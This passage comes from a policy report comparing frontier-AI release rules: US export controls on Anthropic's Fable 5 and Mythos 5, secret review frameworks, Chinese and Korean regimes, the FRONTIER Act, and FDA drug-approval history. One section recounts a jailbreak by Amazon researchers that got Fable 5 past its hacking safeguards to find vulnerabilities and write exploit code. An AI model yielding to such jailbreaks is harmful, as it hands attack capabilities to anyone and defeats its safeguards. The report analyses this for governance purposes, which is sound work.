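The government has also used pressure. On June 12, ten days after the order, it issued the export directive that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whose access officials approved one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), published by the Chinese business news service Yicai. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House was meanwhile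 urging Meta to join the companies that already submitted models for review.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but a developer that has seen the government cut off a rival's foreign customers may not feel free to refuse. Companies in that position bear the burdens of a compulsory system without protections such as published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal.

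The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. They completed the framework by August 1, and on August 4 the White House discussed it with representatives of more than ten companies. Gao reports that the framework covers only closed models, and that officials told the companies they would not seek voluntary tests of open-weight models for now. This is a serious omission, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were leading the work jointly, with no single official in charge.

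The administration has not published the framework. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked for the framework's release. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, which know the rules while their competitors have to guess.

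Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) notes that the administration has a record of using regulatory power to play companies off against one another. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later refused to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September.

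Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing the hacking benchmark would spoil it as a test and might help attackers. But this does not justify hiding which companies take part, how long a review lasts or what happens after a bad result. Officials may also have ordered CAISI to stay silent about its test results, according to reports that US Senator Budd raised with the White House in June (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*).

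On September 29, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models' abilities and conduct, a second internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports. The accord includes the outside check that California and New York removed from their bills, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

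The accord could still matter under state law. If a company copies the four layers into its published framework, California can hold the company to them.

### China and South Korea

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public and exempt companies that use a model only for research or internal work. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

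The assessment has numerical pass marks. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. The model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000. It also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The last rule prevents a model from passing by refusing nearly everything.

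Western laws have nothing this definite, but the tests mainly measure whether a model's answers are acceptable to the state. The listed risks include threats to the political system as well as discrimination and privacy violations. A model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking. The pass marks are also far too low to guard against rare but catastrophic failures, because a model could answer 100 out of 1,000 questions unacceptably and still pass.

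The process is also unpredictable, despite its clear numbers. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model failed the first time for unclear reasons and that approval took months. Carvao warns that an American review could gradually become this kind of licensing unless Congress limits it to a narrow class of models, specifies the risks and sets deadlines.

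South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is much milder. Developers of the largest systems, those that meet a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

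### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is covered | What must be assessed | Who sees it | Can officials stop a release? | Largest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and other systemic risks | AI Office; the public may get summaries | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
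| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own methods | Public; Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries on internal use | No | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Much as in California | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
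| Illinois act | Mainly large frontier developers | Much as in California, plus a yearly compliance audit | Public, auditor and state agencies | No | Civil penalties | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers of closed models that volunteer | Cyber abilities | Federal agencies | Not under the order, though officials have used export controls and informal pressure | None | Order June 2026, framework August 2026 |
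| China's Interim Measures | Public services that could influence opinion | Mainly the content of answers and training data | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | August 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest systems | Risks throughout the system's life | Ministry of Science and ICT | No approval needed, but the ministry can order a violation to stop | 30 million won | January 2026, fines delayed at least a year |

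## Granting a power to delay or block a release

Outside China, current rules generally let officials stop a frontier model only after its release, if at all. A legislature that wants officials to stop a dangerous model before release must give them the power to block it and decide who may use that power, on what evidence and for how long.

### Approval in advance or a power to stop

The most important choice is what happens when officials do nothing. Under an approval rule, the model stays off the market until they agree to its release. Under a stop power, the developer can release it unless they object. Both rules lead to the same result if officials act quickly and the model is plainly safe or plainly dangerous. If its safety is in doubt, only the stop power lets the developer release it.

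The choice also determines who has the burden of proof. A developer seeking approval must show that its model is safe enough, which is hard because a low test score may only reflect weak elicitation. An official who issues a stop order must show that the model is dangerous, perhaps within days and with less access than the developer has. A law could reduce the official's disadvantage by presuming that a model is dangerous if its developer withholds it or its test records.

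A waiting period is a compromise in which the developer hands over the model, waits a fixed time, and may then release it unless officials have objected. If the deadline passes without a decision, the law can allow the release, forbid it or give officials more time. American drug reviewers also have deadlines, but missing one does not allow the drug to go on sale. Automatic release exposes the public to risk when an agency is slow, and automatic refusal holds back the developer because the agency lacks staff. A single short extension, with published reasons, seems fairer to both, though the law still has to provide for an agency that misses the second deadline.

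Some dangers come to light only after release. Officials then need the power to issue emergency orders based on incomplete evidence, so each order should expire quickly unless they find better evidence.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government blocked two models without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic had released both on June 9, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against hacking.

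Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration learned of the researchers' report. It asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and Dario Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

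On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any foreign national, anywhere in the world, to use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American users who were defending critical software.

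Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

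The department regularly sends private letters like this about chips and chipmaking equipment but had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown notes that the department had also never treated use of a model over the internet as an export, and that three of its advisory opinions suggested that remote access to software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. Another novelty, according to Mayer Brown, was the use of a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

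Anthropic also disputed the facts. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models and all of them produced the same exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American export order could withdraw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government did not publish its own evidence when it issued the order. But if the comparison is right, the order withdrew a popular product while attackers could still get the same ability from other models.

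The government relented in stages. On June 26, it let Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. According to Bove, the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. It works more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

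The government had some reason to act first and investigate later. Mythos 5 is better than almost any human at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a jailbreak that unlocked all those abilities in Fable 5 would have given them to anyone with an account. That could justify a shutdown of a few days, but 18 days is harder to justify, because Anthropic pointed out on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and officials could have checked this over the weekend. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

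### What officials could have settled beforehand

The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily other people could find the technique. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the technique would score low on the first.

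If such a scale had been in place before June, the government could have reserved a full shutdown for a broad jailbreak that unlocked new abilities, and set a deadline for fixing a narrow one. Developers should not design the scale alone, because a lenient one would protect them from the order.

Officials could also have prepared narrower restrictions, such as suspending only Fable 5's security work or giving Anthropic a few days to build a nationality check. And they could have decided in advance what would end an order. On June 27, with Mythos 5 partly restored, Fortune (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government.

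Many critics of the order still wanted the government to have a blocking power, but a better one. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block advanced models "in extraordinary situations", but through a clear process that treats companies alike. Amodei had made a similar proposal two days before the letter arrived. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that he called for compulsory testing and for the government to block or reverse releases that failed it.

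### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925 of July 2026, contains the most detailed procedure so far. It would let developers release models without approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

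An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary judgement and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must show it the evidence, prove that the evidence is adequate, and decide within 30 days of the request.
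3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
4. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding based on current facts each time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

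The first two orders could therefore keep a model off the market for 135 days. Every order would have to state what would end it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it stated otherwise, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. That would prevent a developer from evading an order by distilling the blocked model into a new one.

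In June, these rules would have given Anthropic written reasons, access to the evidence and a stated way to get the order lifted. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and the June shutdown would have ended long before then. A Secretary could keep a model off the market for weeks, let the order lapse and never defend it in court. Letting a judge review a provisional order after, say, ten days would close this gap with little loss of safety, because the order could stay in force during the review.

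The Secretary would also have a great deal of personal control. He or she would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice, and could choose the officer who runs the hearing. The bill requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, so a Secretary who published none could act without an assessment.

Another clause would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is meant to stop improvised orders, but a future administration could argue that it did not apply by citing the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, as the June letter did. Congress could prevent this by extending the procedure to national security restrictions on access to a released model.

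### What the developers propose

Anthropic's June framework offers legislators several options. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish its tests, if an outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

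To prevent abuse, the framework suggests that the agency might have to sue for these remedies and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of risk. The second limit is too strict. If the developer and its chosen evaluator both missed a danger that government testers had found, the agency could do nothing. The first limit, requiring a court's agreement, would restrain officials while still letting them use their own evidence.

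Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei went further in November and called for compulsory testing by government agencies or private bodies they license. Under his proposal, the government could block internal training and use as well as releases, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model.

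In June, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

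Khan (2026), in a review also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to advice. Disclosure and liability may be enough for ordinary harms, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline rule also weakens the system most when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. She grants that OpenAI's design has the legitimate aim of not putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

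| Proposal | Before release | Who can block | Grounds | Limits on the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developer publishes its own risk assessment | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days; court review of final orders |
| Anthropic, June | Developer tests and reports; outside evaluators review its work regularly | An agency, or a court at its request | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | Listed violations only; fast court review |
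| Amodei, November | Compulsory outside testing | The government | Unacceptable risk to the public | A defined administrative process |
| OpenAI, June | CAISI evaluation, unless it runs late | Nobody | None | Not needed |

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but any of these plans would still have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) notes of AI bills in general in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

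### Whether large firms would capture the system

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Established companies can afford lawyers, secure test facilities and months of delay, while a new competitor may run out of money waiting. Regulators also depend on the leading companies for expertise, so the tests may come to reflect what those companies already do well. Khan compares compulsory evaluations and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it joins the frontier, and adds that whoever writes the benchmark effectively decides what counts as dangerous.

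The companies' enthusiasm makes this more plausible, since a leader has the most to gain from a rule that makes everyone slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown.

But Karpf concludes that the public should stop trusting such companies with so much power, which is closer to an argument for a strong regulator than against one. Capture is a greater danger under an approval rule, where every newcomer needs a permit, than under an emergency power that officials use rarely. Spending thresholds can exempt small firms from routine duties, and public officials can write the tests and publish the methods. The large developers would also be the most likely targets, as Anthropic was in June. None of this rules out capture, so a legislature should be most suspicious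 of provisions that would burden newcomers but barely affect the leading developers.

### Whether the tests are good enough

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and expert on drug regulation, and Carson Ezell examine what they call approval regulation, in which a company must run required experiments before a government will license its product. They find it a poor fit for frontier AI, at least in any simple form. Officials would struggle to define the product, since developers keep changing models and other companies build on them. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely many of the harms are. The risks may also spread from one system to others, and responsibility is divided among many companies.

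Giving a weak test legal force could do damage. Developers would train their models to pass it, the public would treat a pass as proof of safety, and officials would be slow to replace it. A law written around the Cybench hacking puzzles, for instance, would have lost most of its value once the puzzles became too easy for Mythos Preview.

Carpenter and Ezell think governments can overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests. The problems are a good reason not to require approval for every model yet, but a weaker objection to a temporary stop order, which requires evidence of one serious danger rather than a complete standard of safety. Governments also cannot wait for perfect tests before granting the stop power, because the June order showed that officials will act without them.

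### Lost benefits and political misuse

Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, by Anthropic's account, and they lost the use of it for those 18 days. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their software lost it for two weeks, which may have left some systems open to attack for longer. Officials can easily overlook these losses, because people harmed by a released model can complain, while few people know what a blocked model would have done for them.

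Officials can weigh the benefits lost to a delay against the damage it might prevent. Suppose a 90-day delay costs $2 billion in lost benefits and would prevent $100 billion in damage if the model proved dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 2 per cent (2 ÷ 100). If attackers could soon get a similar model elsewhere, so that the delay prevented only a fifth of the damage, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent. Officials rarely know these figures well, but they can reduce the harm from a mistake by restricting only the dangerous uses or by giving vetted defenders access first.

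A government could also use the power against its opponents. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Just Security noted that this made some people suspect the June order singled Anthropic out. The suspicion could not be tested because the order was secret. When the government lifted the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a phrase that could cover almost any demand. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts safety and governance worldwide.

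Refusing to pass a law would not remove this danger, since the administration found a way to block a model without one. A statute that required published reasons, equal treatment and early court review would leave officials with less freedom than they had in June, provided it also stopped them from using older methods, such as the export letters. It would be worse than no statute if it gave them a new power and left those methods available.

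### How long a national block protects

An American order cannot recall a foreign open-weight model, so a block protects the public only until one matches the blocked model. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimated from general benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated a gap about twice as long for hacking.

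If the block begins on the planned release date, the protection lasts for the length of the block or the length of the gap, whichever is shorter:

| Length of block | Protection, with a 3-month gap | Protection, with a 6–7 month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as in June | 18 days | 18 days |
| 45 days, a provisional order | 45 days | 45 days |
| 135 days, adding a final order | About 91 days | 135 days |
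| 225 days, adding one renewal | About 91 days | About 183–213 days |

If the gap is three months, the last 44 days of a 135-day block would hold back one American company while anyone could download a model of similar ability. For hacking, the same block would be useful for its full length. Officials should therefore estimate the gap for the particular danger before they renew an order. Raschka's general figure could mislead them if the danger is specialised.

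The gap can also change. Foreign developers who learn from an American model's answers would fall further behind if the government kept the model off the market. But another American company might match the blocked model within weeks, and an order under the FRONTIER Act would not cover that company's independently built model. The Secretary would then have to issue another order for the first to protect anyone.

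Amodei's waiting period raises the same problem over a longer time. If each generation of models takes six months to build and the whole wait is added to that, 60 days would stretch the cycle to about eight months and 90 days to about nine. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But competitors who did not wait might erase a three-month lead within two generations if they could keep up their pace without American models to copy. Stanton reports that Amodei would pair domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, Chinese access to foreign data centres, theft and distillation. Amodei's plan depends on those controls working, because American law cannot make a Chinese developer wait.

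## How well pre-approval has worked for drugs, aircraft and chemicals

Companies that make drugs, aircraft and chemicals have long had to deal with a regulator before they sell a new product. Legislators can learn from these industries, but medicine and flying became safer over the past century for many reasons, so regulators did not necessarily cause the improvement. Better evidence comes from comparing countries with different rules, or products that went through different kinds of review.

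### American drug law before and after thalidomide

The United States began checking drugs before sale because of a poisoning. In 1937, a company sold a liquid version of an antibacterial drug after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The liquid contained an antifreeze chemical and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models in a similar way to aircraft.

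Congress responded in 1938 with a waiting period like those some people now propose for AI. A company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell the drug if officials did not object within 60 days, which they could extend to 180.

Under the 1938 law, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the American market because the company had not tested it adequately. The sedative caused severe birth defects in Europe. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, attributes the American outcome to luck and to a dedication that no system should count on.

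Thalidomide still harmed Americans, because the law barely regulated experiments. The company had given doctors more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and about 20,000 patients took the drug, including at least 624 pregnant women. Doctors did not have to tell patients it was experimental. Seidman counts ten babies with deformities whose mothers took tablets supplied within the United States, while an FDA history cited in *Certified Safe* puts the American total at 17. AI rules that apply only at release have the same gap, since a developer's staff and chosen partners may be using the model before then.

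In 1962, Congress made three changes:

- A company had to prove through controlled trials that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe.
- It had to submit its plans for human trials to the FDA, which could stop or change them, and obtain the participants' consent.
- A drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had run out of time.

The thalidomide episode supports the new controls on trials. It is not evidence that requiring proof of effectiveness prevents such disasters, because officials had already blocked the drug under the old law.

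Companies now usually test a drug in three phases. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, which is highly critical of the FDA, the first phase usually involves fewer than 100 healthy volunteers and the second involves several hundred people. The third is generally larger. This sequence gives researchers a chance to discover that a drug is dangerous while few people are taking it.

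All this greatly increased the paperwork. Seidman reports that one company, Parke-Davis, submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### What the proof requirement found

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* says that thirty expert panels reviewed about 3,400 of these products, which had 16,000 approved uses, and found only 12 per cent effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* says that officials had accepted about 2,225 of them as effective for at least one use by 1984. The other 1,175 or so, roughly a third, had no proven use.

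This is the most direct evidence that requiring proof made a difference. The panels examined drugs that had passed the weaker test, so a general improvement in medicine cannot explain the result. But the panels mainly assessed whether the drugs worked, and their review does not show how many people the new rule saved from injury.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 amendments cost patients far more than they saved. He counted new chemical entities, drugs based on a chemical no company had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

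To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman built a statistical model using data from the 15 years up to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs companies had already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than were actually introduced, and Peltzman attributed the entire difference to the amendments.

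He then compared the United States with Britain. American companies introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 per cent. His model put the American shortfall in the later period at 66 per cent. Thalidomide had frightened people in both countries, so the comparison helps to separate the effect of the American law from that of a general loss of enthusiasm for new drugs.

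Having fewer new drugs would be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a drug that did not live up to its maker's claims. Before 1962, however, demand for new drugs had hardly changed four years after their launch, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on bad ones. Seidman summarises his annual estimates:

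| Effect of the 1962 amendments | Value to consumers per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | Gain of about $100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less competition and higher prices | Loss of about $50 million |
| Net effect | Loss of $250–350 million |

Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. According to Mulligan's sympathetic reassessment, *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), the estimate influenced American policy for decades.

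The FDA attacked Peltzman's study at Senate hearings in 1973. It pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before the amendments. Companies introduced 63 new chemical entities in 1959 and 27 at the low point just before the law passed. But Peltzman's model accounted for that drop, and the FDA did not address the model. The agency also said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the FDA's definition of importance was subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

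A more damaging objection is that doctors' demand is a poor measure of whether a drug works. Patients often recover on their own, so a doctor may keep prescribing a useless drug for years. The expert panels' results support this, because many of the drugs that failed their review had been on sale for a decade or more.

Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, demanded that Peltzman name a valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman named practolol, a heart drug available in Britain that had advantages for some patients with asthma. Its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later because it had seriously damaged some patients' eyes. One drug cannot settle the argument, but this case shows how hard it is to judge the value of a missing product before people have used it for long.

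Other evidence supports the claim that Americans waited longer. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, a University of Rochester team examined nine areas of medicine from 1962 to early 1979 and found that three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. The American law therefore probably reduced or delayed the supply of new drugs substantially. Peltzman's figure for the harm to patients is much less certain, and his main paper did not cover safety. In a longer study, he concluded that the amendments had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary advance, but Seidman considers that analysis highly speculative.

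Part of the delay came from how officials used their power. FDA staff told Seidman that one reviewer, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already, had such influence that the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Politicians rarely punished this kind of caution. The FDA's commissioner said that he could not find one congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

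Delaying approval can also push people towards worse alternatives. Mulligan argues that patients waiting for an approved treatment may turn to remedies the FDA does not control. AI users waiting for officials to approve a model could similarly switch to an open-weight model that no regulator has examined.

### Problems that appeared after approval

Even a demanding approval process misses many safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32 per cent) had at least one new safety problem serious enough for the FDA to act. The actions were 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The first action typically came 4.2 years after approval.

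Drug trials can miss rare side effects partly because they are small. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 cases among a million later users.

The FDA sometimes approves a drug early on preliminary evidence and lets the company supply the remaining evidence later. Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety events among drugs that received this accelerated approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69 per cent) later needed some safety action, and 2 left the market for safety reasons. The 69 per cent figure,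 which includes ordinary label warnings, is therefore not comparable with Downing's 32 per cent.

These figures show that approval without later monitoring would have left doctors unaware of serious risks in nearly a third of new drugs. They do not show that approval failed, because Downing and colleagues had no comparison group of unapproved drugs, and new warnings are partly a result of monitoring. Only 3 of the 222 drugs proved so dangerous that they left the market.

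More legal power does not always make monitoring faster. In 2007, Congress let the FDA order further studies and label changes. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that a review of 560 drugs found no significant overall change in how long the first safety action took, although some kinds of action came sooner.

### Whether deadlines made approvals worse

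In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications within 12 months (later 10), or 6 months for the most important drugs. If the FDA missed its targets too often, it risked losing millions of dollars that paid its reviewers.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn that drugs approved just before a deadline were much more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said that many more were missing from the FDA's own records. The link remained in the corrected figures, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. But the corrected percentages imply only about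 13 drugs with serious problems in the deadline group and about 11 in the other, so a handful of errors could change the result noticeably.

A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), showed that the deadlines changed when officials acted. For drugs with a six-month limit, the chance of approval in the sixth month was about eight times that in the fourth, and it fell sharply after the deadline. There was no such peak before 1992. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline again had more safety problems. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials who were short of time paid too little attention to warning labels and risk-management plans.

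Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagreed in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had taken part in the earlier dispute. When they corrected what they considered errors in the data and allowed for other differences between the drugs, the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. Downing and colleagues later found a link in their own set of drugs.

| Analysis | Drugs | Result for drugs approved near a deadline |
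|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, original | Approved from 1993 | 14% had serious problems, against 3% of other drugs |
| The same study, corrected | 314 approved 1993–2005 | 15%, against 5% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Approved 1993–2007 | 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal |
| Schick and colleagues | Corrected version of the 2011 data | No robust or significant link |
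| Downing and colleagues | 222 approved 2001–2010 | 1.9 times as many safety events |

Besides rushing, another possible explanation is that drugs with doubtful results take longer to review, so they are more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later. Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half as many safety events as the others, which fits this explanation. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for it by comparing deadline drugs with drugs approved at a similar point in their review before the deadlines existed, and still found a difference. A deadline that falls in the middle of a difficult review probably does some harm, but how much is uncertain. For AI, this favours letting officials extend the review of a few hard cases over giving them unlimited time for every model.

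### What frontier AI shares with drugs

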